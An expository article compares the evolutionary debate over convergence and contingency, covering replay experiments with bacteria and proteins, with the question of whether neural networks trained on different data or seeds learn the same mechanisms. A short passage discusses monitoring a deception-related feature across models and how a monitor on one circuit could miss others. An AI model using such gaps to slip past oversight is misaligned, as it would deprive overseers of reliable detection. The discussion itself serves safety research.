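# Convergence and contingency in neural networks trained on different data

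## The dispute over replaying evolution and its counterpart in neural networks

Convergence and contingency are rival explanations of how a historical process reaches its outcome. An outcome is convergent when independent histories lead to it because they are subject to the same constraints. It is contingent when a different starting point or different earlier events would have led to a different outcome. Evolutionary biologists have argued over the two since the late 1980s, mostly about whether life on Earth would look the same if it evolved again. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally now face a similar question. Two language models with similar abilities may have learned from different text, and their similar answers are not enough to tell whether they compute those answers in the same way.

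### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould framed the dispute with a thought experiment. He asked what would happen if the tape of life were rewound to some point in the distant past, with everything afterwards erased, and played again. He drew on the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia that preserves many Cambrian animals with no living descendants. It also preserves *Pikaia*, the earliest chordate then known and a possible ancestor of the vertebrates. If the Cambrian survivors came through because they were better built, the same animals would survive every replay. Gould thought their survival was closer to a lottery among forms that were about equally well adapted, so *Pikaia* could die out in a replay and humans would then never appear.

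Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had worked on the same fossils, drew the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution* (2010), he argues that evolution has "surprisingly few choices", citing the number of convergences as evidence. The protein coats of viruses closely resemble those of carboxysomes, compartments inside some bacteria, although the two have separate origins. Bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of cells without a nucleus, each evolved a rotating flagellar motor. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have a counterpart in the poison-arrow frogs of tropical America but none in Asia. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (2026) recounts his comparison of evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean. American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) quotes a shorter statement of the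 idea: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". According to the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET. So where is he?*, he extends the argument to other planets, where he expects creatures resembling humans to have evolved.

A list of convergences can't show how common convergence is, because it leaves out the lineages that met the same conditions and evolved differently. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, accept that convergence is more common than many biologists would have expected, but they also say that its frequency is hard to measure, and they give examples of lineages that did not converge. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses a long finger, because primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers. Losos said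 in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that collecting more examples of either kind is no longer useful, and that the open question is why convergence occurs in some cases and not in others.

### Two senses of contingency

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "contingency". The philosopher John Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), found two claims in Gould's writing. The unpredictability claim is that evolution can lead from a single starting point to different outcomes, even in indistinguishable environments, because mutations arise at random and in a random order. The causal-dependence claim is that different starting points lead to different outcomes, even in the same environment.

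Beatty explains causal dependence with a marble in a bowl. A marble at the bottom could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started. Gould denied that evolution works like this. Whales and fish both lack legs, which would not help them, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have small pelvic bones that natural selection has not removed. The earlier state of a lineage can be necessary for an outcome without being enough to guarantee it.

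Gould described the thought experiment in one place as replaying evolution "from an identical starting point" and in another as replaying it after altering some early event very slightly. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty argues for the identical start, since the altered version doesn't explain how the first small difference arose. Blount and colleagues, reading the same book, think Gould more often had the altered version in mind. The difference matters in practice because biologists have built experiments on both readings.

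Here, chance means the variation among repeated runs with the same start and the same conditions, and contingency means dependence on the start or on earlier events. Over long periods the two become hard to separate, because a mutation that arises by chance becomes part of the history on which later mutations depend. This is why Blount and colleagues treat Beatty's two senses as facets of one property.

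### Descent, parallelism and convergence

Similarity between two lineages is evidence of convergence only if they did not inherit it from a common ancestor. Beetles and dragonflies both have wings because an ancestor of all winged insects had them. Biologists call this inherited similarity homology. Birds, bats and insects acquired their wings separately (*Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*), so their wings are convergent. Parallelism, the repeated evolution of a trait from a recent common ancestor, lies between homology and convergence. Conway Morris counts at least two origins of flight, and conceivably four, among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes the birds. Theropods already walked on two legs and had modified skin coverings, so they were part of the way to being birds before any of them flew.

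Whether a trait counts as convergent can also depend on which part of it is considered. Bird and bat wings are convergent as wings, but the forelimbs inside them come from a shared four-limbed ancestor. The camera eyes of octopuses and humans evolved independently and look much alike, but the nerves leave the octopus retina from behind, so the octopus eye lacks the blind spot found in vertebrate eyes. *Developmental Principles* raises the possibility that the genes for such eyes already existed in a common ancestor, where they served some other purpose, which would make the convergence partly an illusion.

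Biologists have never agreed on where parallelism ends and convergence begins. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, compare two criteria: whether both lineages started from the same ancestral state, and whether the same developmental machinery produced the trait. The second is vague, because "the same" could mean the same mutation, the same gene or merely the same pathway. Scossa and colleagues prefer to call the whole spectrum convergence, and so do Blount and colleagues. But the distinction is worth keeping for the replay question, because when close relatives repeatedly evolve the same trait, the cause may be their shared genes, which are a product of history.

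The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean are a good test of that worry. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico each have a short-legged lizard that lives on twigs and a longer-legged one that lives on tree trunks and the ground, and no species lives on more than one of the islands. Losos and his team reported in 1998 that a twig lizard's closest relatives are usually other lizards on its own island. The types therefore evolved repeatedly, which counts against a strong dependence on history. But every colonist belonged to one genus, and Blount and colleagues conclude from field and laboratory work that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and becomes less so as lineages spend longer apart.

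### Training a network and looking inside it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Engineers train it on a body of data called a corpus. They feed in a batch of text, measure how wrong the predictions are, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. The weights start out random, set by a number called the random seed, which usually also fixes the order of the data. The long first round of training, on a broad corpus, produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights on a smaller dataset, for example to make the model follow instructions.

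As text passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. This list is a point h in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total and components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction v in the activation space, so that v·h is large when the property is present. A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform an identifiable computation. A mechanism is the algorithm by which the model produces a behaviour, together with the components that carry it out.

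Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, review the tools for studying these internals. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations h. Given labelled examples, such as true and false statements, a researcher fits a direction w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. Fitting the probe does not change the model. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

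Researchers test what the model uses by changing its activations. In steering, they replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength, and check whether the behaviour changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second output changes to match the first. The copied activations can also come from a different model.

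Sparse autoencoders address a separate difficulty, which is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things because models pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that approximates h as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and only a few of the coefficients f are above zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry corresponds to one feature a person can name.

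### The universality hypothesis

Such tools let a researcher study one model at a time, but the findings may not apply to other models. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues were optimistic that they would. Working mainly with image classifiers, they made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weighted connections join features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The last claim is the universality hypothesis. Olah was most struck by the circuits. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he describes networks with different designs in which the same neurons end up joined by the same weights.

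Later statements of universality are more cautious about data. Sawant and Krejčí define it as the claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses much the same wording. Defined this way, the hypothesis does not cover networks trained on dissimilar data. Even for identical data, it has been disputed since a 2023 study reported unrelated circuits in small networks that had learned the same arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes weak universality, in which models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the encodings also approach a common form. It concludes that such hypotheses hold in some settings and fail in others.

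Explanations of why universality would hold also differ. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that networks learn similar representations from different image collections, and suggests that this may be because the data share structure. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions a bolder proposal, which grew out of comparing networks with brains, that all such systems reach the same representations largely regardless of design or task. The two explanations make different predictions for when the data change. If the similarity comes from structure in the data, removing that structure should remove the similarity.

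### From lineages to training runs

The biological terms apply fairly well to training. A training run corresponds to a lineage, and the corpus and training objective correspond to its environment. The ancestor is the set of initial weights or, in fine-tuning, the base model. Two fine-tuned models are similar by descent when they share a circuit that their base model already had, and they show parallelism when fine-tuning makes the same new change in both. Convergence in the strict sense occurs only when separately initialized and separately trained models form the same mechanism because they face the same constraints.

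Gould's claim is hard to apply to models trained on different data because it was about lineages in the same environment, and a different corpus is a different environment. For example, Python marks the end of a block of code with indentation, while C uses braces. If a model trained on Python has a circuit for tracking indentation and a model trained on C does not, the difference is due to adaptation, because such a circuit would have helped the C model little. A difference between two models is evidence of contingency only if the same mechanism would have been useful on both corpora and the models still learned different ones. Agreement between models needs similar care, because two corpora from the public web overlap heavily, so the models may have had nearly the same environment.

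Random seeds fit the scheme imperfectly, because a new seed changes the initial weights, which in Beatty's terms is a change of starting point. It still makes sense to count the seed's effect as chance, since the initial weights contain nothing learned and come from the same distribution whatever the seed. A rerun with the same seed, data and software should reproduce the same model, apart from small numerical differences caused by the hardware, so replaying a network from an identical start is uninformative unless the experimenter introduces some chance.

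Evolution and training also produce change in different ways. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and selection then changes how common they are in a population. Training has no population, and each step moves every weight in a calculated direction. Researchers therefore can't use how often evolution repeats itself to estimate how often training does. They can borrow questions and experimental designs from biology, but they have to measure the frequencies in networks.

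The question of whether models trained on different data compute things in the same way includes several questions that need different comparisons. In the table, "relevant statistics" means the regularities in the data that make a mechanism useful. For example, Python and Haskell both use indentation to mark blocks, so corpora in these languages share a statistic that a C corpus mostly lacks.

| What the experimenter changes | If the mechanisms agree | If the mechanisms differ |
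|---|---|---|
| Only the seed; the data stay the same | Chance has little effect on the mechanism | Several mechanisms fit the same data, and chance selects among them |
| The data, keeping the relevant statistics | Convergence | Contingency, once chance is ruled out |
| The data, removing the relevant statistics | The mechanism has another cause, such as the network's design | Adaptation to the data |
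| The starting model, with the same further training | Training overrides the past | Contingency on the starting model |

A study of models trained on different corpora needs a baseline comparison of models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds. If changing the seed makes models differ as much as changing the corpus does, the corpus does not explain the differences. Many language-model experiments fine-tune one base model on several datasets. Because the resulting models share a starting point, similarities among them may reflect only parallelism or traits inherited from the base model.

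### Four levels of sameness

Every cell of that table depends on being able to tell whether two mechanisms agree. In biology, that depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. C4 photosynthesis, a way of concentrating carbon dioxide inside the leaf, has evolved at least 61 times, according to Scossa and colleagues, but with different enzymes, pathways and leaf anatomy. Similarly, in laboratory replays of evolution, populations that match in fitness tend to differ more in their other traits and in their genes.

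Two neural networks can agree at four levels. They agree in behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and in algorithm if they reach those outputs through the same intermediate steps. They agree in components if corresponding parts carry out those steps, which requires a rule for deciding which parts correspond. Sean Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that an attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary but its layer is not, so one can compare heads by their depth in the network and their relation to other heads. Finally, two networks agree in the geometry of their representations if the same inputs lie close together or far apart in activation space. They can share this arrangement without sharing any individual neuron. Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, make the same distinction between research that matches single neurons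 across models and research that scores only the similarity structure.

Two networks small enough to check by hand show how networks can match at one level and differ at another. Their task is exclusive-or, which takes inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Each network has two hidden units. The notation [x]₊ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Network A: output = [a − b]₊ + [b − a]₊

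Network B: output = [a + b]₊ − 2[a + b − 1]₊

| Input (a, b) | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The two networks behave identically on the four inputs but use different algorithms. Network A detects "a without b" and "b without a" and adds the results. Network B counts the ones and makes a correction when there are two. Their geometry also differs. A maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point, while B maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point. Both have zero error on the four inputs, so the error alone does not favour either network during training. Their outputs can differ on other inputs. For example, on (2, 0), A outputs 2 and B outputs 0.

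Splitting the first hidden unit of A into two copies, each with half the original output weight, produces a network that follows the same algorithm with three components instead of two. Its geometry differs slightly, because the point for (1, 0) lies at distance √2 from the origin instead of 1. The levels therefore do not form a strict hierarchy, and a measurement at one level cannot replace measurements at the others.

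The example also contains a small version of the safety problem. Suppose we want to detect when both inputs are on. In network B, the second hidden unit signals exactly this. In network A, no probe on the hidden layer can detect it, because the activations for (1, 1) are the same as those for (0, 0). A detector built on B would therefore fail on A, although both networks pass the same tests.

### What safety research would gain from universality

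Safety researchers look inside models because good behaviour under test may not carry over to other situations. Sawant and Krejčí argue against relying on training from human feedback for this reason, since it can produce the desired behaviour without guaranteeing anything about the underlying reasoning. If a feature that accompanies deception, for instance, were universal, researchers could find it once and then monitor it in every later model; otherwise, they would have to search again in each new model. Sawant and Krejčí also say that without universality, the effort to understand large language models is practically doomed. That seems too strong, since a developer can study each model it deploys afresh, though this takes more work. *On the geometry and topology of representations* raises a harder problem: one large model might contain many separate circuits for a single task, so a monitor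 on one circuit would miss the others.

How much universality is enough depends on the tool. With weak universality, a researcher knows which algorithm to look for in a new model, but not where it is. Engineers who borrow designs from nature are in a similar position. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design* (2026) warns that when many organisms solve the same problem, the problem is real, but no particular solution need transfer. A researcher can reuse a probe's direction w unchanged only if the two models represent the property along the same axes. If they share only their geometry, the researcher first has to fit a translation from one activation space to the other. For steering, the new model must also use the direction to produce the behaviour, or adding it to the activations won't have the intended effect.

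## Replay experiments with bacteria and proteins

Gould thought nobody could carry out his thought experiment, but biologists have since run small versions of it, mostly with microbes. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies, which use three main designs. In a parallel replay, initially identical populations evolve under the same conditions, so any differences between them are due to chance. In an analytic replay, researchers restart a population from frozen samples of its past to find out when a particular outcome became likely. In a historical difference experiment, populations that have already diverged evolve under the same new conditions, which tests whether selection can overcome the effects of their different histories.

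### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

The longest parallel replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. They live in flasks of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population to fresh broth, where it takes between six and seven generations to grow back to its former size. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can compare them with their descendants or restart evolution from them. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

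All twelve populations became much fitter than their ancestor, grew faster and evolved larger cells. They also acquired mutations in many of the same genes. Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) describes the genomes of 264 clones from the experiment. In lineages that had kept a low mutation rate, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in just 2% of the protein-coding genes. But populations very rarely shared the exact same mutation. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026) reports that replicate populations of budding yeast also often change the same genes or pathways, but that the exact mutations are usually unpredictable. The genes involved differ substantially from those in *E. coli*, partly because the two experiments used different growth conditions.

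Populations with similar fitness in the flask can also differ in other environments. The fitness of the twelve populations varies considerably when researchers grow them on foods other than glucose, much as the two exclusive-or networks gave different outputs outside their task.

### The population that came to use citrate

The broth has always contained citrate as well, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, because under those conditions it doesn't make the protein that carries citrate into the cell. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the others because its bacteria had evolved the ability to grow on citrate.

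Zachary Blount, who joined the laboratory the following year, describes two possible explanations in American Scientist. The population might have had a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the twelve populations at any time. Or the ability to use citrate might have required several mutations, some of which only this population had already accumulated. Blount tested these explanations by restarting the population from frozen clones that could not yet use citrate. If the first explanation were correct, early and late clones should have evolved the ability equally often. In almost three years of work, covering more than 40 trillion cells, the ability evolved again 17 times, always from clones of generation 20,000 or later. Seventeen events are too few to show precisely when the population changed, but Blount also found that later clones gained the ability by mutation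 at a much higher rate than the ancestor did.

Later work identified much of the history behind the bacteria's ability to use citrate. Some of the bacteria leaked acetate as they consumed glucose, and other lineages evolved to live on it. The mutations that improved acetate use changed a metabolic cycle that also processes citrate. At around generation 31,000, a stretch of DNA was copied next to itself, which put the gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. When researchers removed the last of the acetate mutations from early citrate users, the ability to use citrate became harmful.

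Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) found in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that competition mattered too. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial even in the original ancestor, but any early citrate user would have lost to rivals with large improvements in glucose use. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful for a time.

This contingency depends on the conditions of the experiment. One flask's history made citrate use likely there, but other researchers have obtained citrate-using *E. coli* without that history by selecting for them intensely over long periods, so a different environment can also make citrate use likely. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) discusses how to interpret the case and confirms that no further citrate users have arisen in Lenski's flasks in another 20 years.

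In other cases, selection outweighed the effects of earlier evolution. Michael Travisano and colleagues took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and founded three new populations from each. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose instead of glucose. The clones differed greatly in initial fitness on maltose, but their descendants quickly became similar in fitness. Blount and colleagues note that in several later experiments of this kind, fitness converged while genetic differences remained.

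### Separating chance from contingency in a protein

The maltose experiment has several starting points and several replicates of each. Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) explain why a study needs both in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*. A single run from one start can reveal neither chance nor contingency. Several runs from one start can reveal chance, but not contingency, because they all share the same past. If researchers do one run from each of several starts and the outcomes differ, they can't tell whether chance or the starting point caused the difference. They can separate the two only with replicate runs from several starts. Such runs can also reveal what Xie and colleagues call necessity, where every run from every start reaches the same outcome.

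Xie and colleagues applied this design to the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control whether a cell destroys itself. Some members bind two partner proteins, BID and NOXA. Others, including human BCL-2, bind only BID, because their lineage lost the ability to bind NOXA hundreds of millions of years ago. The researchers inferred the sequences of extinct ancestral proteins from modern sequences and the proteins' family tree, then synthesized the ancestors. They chose six starting proteins, two modern human ones and four ancestors. The three that bound both partners had to lose NOXA binding, and the three that bound only BID had to gain it.

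To impose this selection, they put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria and arranged for the virus to spread only if its protein had the right binding behaviour. They ran four replicates from each starting point and discarded one of the 24 because of contamination. Each replicate lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

Every replicate evolved the binding behaviour that the researchers selected for, so the functional outcome was necessary, but the sequences varied widely. Across all the runs, 100 new amino acid states (particular amino acids at particular positions in the protein) reached a frequency above 5%. Of these, 73 appeared in only one run, and only four appeared in more than one run and from more than one starting protein. On average, two runs from the same starting protein differed in 78% of the states they had acquired, and two runs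 from different starting proteins under the same selection differed in 92%. Among the starting proteins that had to gain NOXA binding, runs from the two most distantly related produced 40 new states, of which only one occurred from both.

To put numbers on the two effects, Xie and colleagues used genetic variance, the probability that two randomly drawn copies of the protein differ at a given position. Let Vr be this probability when both copies come from the same replicate, Vg when they come from the pooled replicates of one start, and Vt when they come from different starts. Then:

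Effect of chance = Vg / Vr ≈ 1.3

Effect of contingency = Vt / Vg ≈ 1.8

Combined effect = Vt / Vr ≈ 2.4

A ratio of 1 means no effect. The combined effect is the product of the effects of chance and contingency, because Vg cancels. The effect of contingency grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. For proteins as far apart as human BCL-2 and human MCL-1, another member of the family, contingency roughly doubled the variance, an increase about three times as large as the one due to chance.

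These figures come from one protein family under artificial conditions. Large populations, strong selection and high mutation rates probably made the runs more repeatable than natural evolution. But a protein in an animal cell also has to bind other partners, which may leave it fewer acceptable sequences than the experiment allowed.

### Epistasis

Contingency arose in this experiment because of epistasis, meaning that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) points out that without epistasis for fitness, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones.

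Xie and colleagues tested for epistasis by moving mutations between proteins. They first confirmed that the sets of mutations that recurred in runs from the same starting protein were enough to change that protein's binding. They then put each set into the other starting proteins that had been under the same selection. Eleven of the twelve transfers failed because the mutations either damaged BID binding or did not produce the intended change in NOXA binding. The one successful transfer was between the two most similar proteins, and the reverse transfer failed.

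Epistasis can also make the outcome depend on chance among runs that start from the same protein. All four runs from human MCL-1 acquired the mutation v189G, which strongly reduced NOXA binding, but only in combination with other mutations that did not have this effect on their own. These other mutations differed from run to run because several sets would work, and chance determined which one each run acquired.

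The same dependence appears in natural evolution. Joseph Thornton's group studied a receptor that evolved to respond only to the hormone cortisol, and identified five mutations that had narrowed its response. When they put those five into the reconstructed ancestral receptor, it stopped responding to any hormone. It worked only after they added two more mutations that had no effect on hormone sensitivity by themselves.

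Biologists often picture the effects of epistasis as a landscape where each genotype's height is its fitness. With strong epistasis the landscape is rugged, meaning it has many peaks, and theorists once expected populations to get stuck on low ones. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, review newer measurements, including one of more than 260,000 variants of a bacterial enzyme. That landscape had many peaks, but upward steps still led to the highest one from many starting points. They suggest that ruggedness does more to make evolution less predictable than to trap populations.

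A protein's history can still prevent it from evolving a function. Xie and colleagues took two evolved variants of human BCL-2 that had gained the same binding behaviour as human MCL-1, and selected them to bind NOXA but not BID. Human MCL-1 adapted readily, but both variants died out. Proteins that behave the same way can therefore respond differently to the same selection.

### How often wild populations reuse genes

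Laboratory experiments last only days or decades. To estimate repeatability over longer periods, Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012), in *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, searched the literature for traits that had evolved more than once in the wild. Of 1,612 publications, 25 met their criteria. Some were mapping studies, in which researchers cross animals or plants that have the trait with ones that lack it, then search the whole genome for the genes responsible. Others were candidate-gene studies, which test one or a few genes chosen in advance.

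For mapping studies, they measured gene reuse as the overlap between two populations' lists of contributing genes:

PS = Σ min(pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂)

Here pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂ are the shares of the change in the trait that gene i accounts for in populations 1 and 2. Suppose gene A accounts for 70% of the change and gene B for 30% in population 1, while genes A and C each account for 50% in population 2. Only A contributes in both, so PS is 0.5.

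The mean probability of gene reuse was 0.32 in mapping studies and 0.55 in candidate-gene studies. If all available genes were equally likely to contribute, these values would correspond to about three genes (1/0.32 ≈ 3.1) and two genes, respectively. Many more genes can affect most traits, so evolution seems to reuse a small subset of them. Reuse was less likely when the populations' common ancestor was older. The probability fell from about 0.8 for the most recent ancestors to about 0.1 in mapping studies and 0.4 in candidate-gene studies for the oldest.

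The decline is only modestly statistically significant (p = 0.04, one-tailed). The gap between the two kinds of study is not significant, but Conte and colleagues give reasons to expect one. A candidate-gene study can find only the gene it tests for, and researchers may be less likely to publish when that gene plays no part.

*Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation* (Chaturvedi, Digumarthi and Setia, 2025), a review of genomic methods, supports the decline and calls divergence time a key determinant of gene reuse. Close relatives often inherit the same useful gene variants from their common ancestor, so selection can act on the same variants in both. The review therefore separates reuse of a gene from reuse of a particular variant of it, which few studies have measured. It also notes that traits influenced by many genes tend to be less repeatable genetically, because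 many combinations of genes can produce the same result.

Wild populations rarely face exactly the same conditions, so differences in environment could explain some of the decline. Thorhölludottir, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced Parallel Gene Expression Evolution With Increasing Genetic Divergence*, removed most of that uncertainty by letting fruit flies evolve in the same hot laboratory environment for at least 85 generations. For each pair of populations, they divided the number of genes whose activity had changed in both by the number whose activity had changed in either. This overlap averaged 0.28 for replicates from one founding population, ranged from 0.18 to 0.24 for populations from different continents, and was 0.10 for two different species. The overlap was generally higher when they grouped genes by biological function.

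The trait studied also matters. Ord and Summers (2015), in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, surveyed ten years of reports of repeated evolution in animals. Most reports of repeated changes in body form came from close relatives, while reports of similar behaviour and physiology were also common among distant ones. Distant relatives also often evolved different structures that do the same job. The survey counted published cases, so its results may partly reflect what biologists choose to study.

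Blount and colleagues conclude from the replay experiments that outcomes repeat less often the more the lineages have diverged. They also conclude that lineages change the same gene or pathway more often than they acquire the same mutation. Any statement that evolution is repeatable therefore needs to specify how closely related the lineages are and whether it refers to mutations, genes or pathways.

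### Crossing corpora with seeds

Xie's design can be applied to neural networks by treating the corpus as the starting protein and the random seed as the replicate. A researcher trains a model on every combination of several corpora and several seeds, then compares the mechanisms of every pair of models. Xie and colleagues kept selection the same for the starting proteins they compared, so the corpora should likewise all share the statistics that make the mechanism useful.

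Suppose the mechanism of interest tracks an open bracket until it closes, and the corpora are news articles, fiction and Python code. The researcher first edits the corpora so that brackets are equally common and equally deeply nested in all three. Training with three seeds per corpus gives nine models and 36 pairs. The researcher then gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on how the two models process the same test inputs. All the scores below are invented.

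| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Mean similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A model with itself, measured on two halves of the test inputs | 9 | 0.95 |
| Same corpus, different seeds | 9 | 0.80 |
| Different corpora, same seed | 9 | 0.62 |
| Different corpora, different seeds | 18 | 0.60 |

A model compared with itself scores 0.95 instead of 1 because of measurement error, so 0.95 is the highest score a pair could be expected to reach. Changing only the seed lowers similarity from 0.95 to 0.80, a drop of 0.15. Changing the corpus as well lowers it by a further 0.20, to 0.60. If the researcher had trained only one model per corpus, each with its own seed, the only score between models would have been about 0.60, and the researcher could easily have attributed the whole drop of 0.35 to the corpora.

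Models trained on different corpora with the same seed start from identical weights, so they might resemble each other for that reason alone. Crossing the seeds with the corpora allows a check for this that isn't possible with proteins. Models that share a seed have a similarity score of 0.62, compared with 0.60 for models that don't, which suggests that the shared initial weights matter little.

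Averaging similarity over pairs of corpora can hide the effect of the distance between them. Suppose networks trained with different seeds have a mean similarity of 0.74 between news and fiction, 0.55 between news and code, and 0.51 between fiction and code. The average is 0.60, but nearly all of the corpus effect comes from comparisons with code. In Xie's experiment, contingency likewise grew with the distance between starting proteins.

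The size of each effect also depends on the scale. Xie and colleagues used ratios of differences. Here the difference is 1 minus the similarity, which is 0.05 for a model with itself, 0.20 across seeds, and 0.40 across both corpora and seeds. On that scale the seed multiplies the difference by four and the corpus by two, so the seed appears to matter more. Subtracting the similarities made the corpus appear to matter more. A study should therefore report the scores themselves and choose its scale before seeing them.

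The 36 pairs also provide less evidence than 36 independent pairs would, because each of the nine models appears in eight of them. One way to test the corpus effect is to shuffle the corpus labels among models with the same seed and count how often a shuffled grouping separates the models as well as the real one does. With three corpora and three seeds there are only 36 possible groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or about 0.03. With two seeds there are only six, so the test could never reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

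A researcher who searches each new model only for a circuit already known from another model can show that the circuit is present, but will miss a different circuit that does the same job. This approach resembles a candidate-gene study. Searching the whole model is closer to a mapping study and gives a fairer estimate of how often circuits recur.

The transfer experiments are harder to copy in neural networks. Researchers can line up related proteins position by position, so Xie and colleagues knew where each mutation belonged in another protein. Neurons have no fixed order, and a circuit moved from one model to another could fail because its inputs and outputs were connected to the wrong places. A failed transfer is evidence of something like epistasis only if the researcher has first matched the parts of the two models and shown that the matching works for other circuits.

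## Networks trained on the same data from different random starts

Researchers train the same architecture on the same data with different random seeds to measure how much chance affects a network's mechanisms. They have done this with image classifiers, small networks that learn arithmetic, and language models. The results provide the baseline for the crossed experimental design.

### Matching neurons in image classifiers

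In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier on the same photographs, each from its own random initial weights. The four networks' accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded how strongly each neuron responded to the same test images, then calculated the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another.

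Some neurons had counterparts in the other network with correlations close to 1. For others, the closest match had a correlation of only about 0.3, so their features seem to have formed in only one network. On average, neurons matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

When Li and colleagues forced a one-to-one pairing, some neurons got much worse matches. They suggest that two networks may devote different numbers of neurons to the same subject. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one face neuron is left over and must be paired with an unrelated one. They also found groups of neurons that covered the same small subspace in different networks but divided it along different directions. Comparing single neurons misses this similarity.

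### The clock and the pizza

Matching neurons between two networks can show that they have similar parts, but not that they follow the same algorithm. To compare algorithms, researchers have mostly used tasks simple enough to analyse completely. The most popular is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number p. With p = 12, it is the arithmetic of a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c, and the c with the highest score is its answer.

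Trained networks tend to place the numbers on a circle, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies of the task. The number a sits at an angle of 360° × k × a/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described networks that find the answer by adding the two numbers' angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the clock and describes a second one, the pizza.

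Take 10 + 3 with p = 12 and k = 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. The number 10 sits at 300°, which is the point (0.50, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90°, which is (0, 1). The clock adds the angles using the trigonometric formulas for sums:

x = cos 300° × cos 90° − sin 300° × sin 90° = 0.87

y = sin 300° × cos 90° + cos 300° × sin 90° = 0.50

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°, where the number 1 sits. Each answer's score is the cosine of the angle between this point and the answer's position. That gives 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7, which is on the opposite side.

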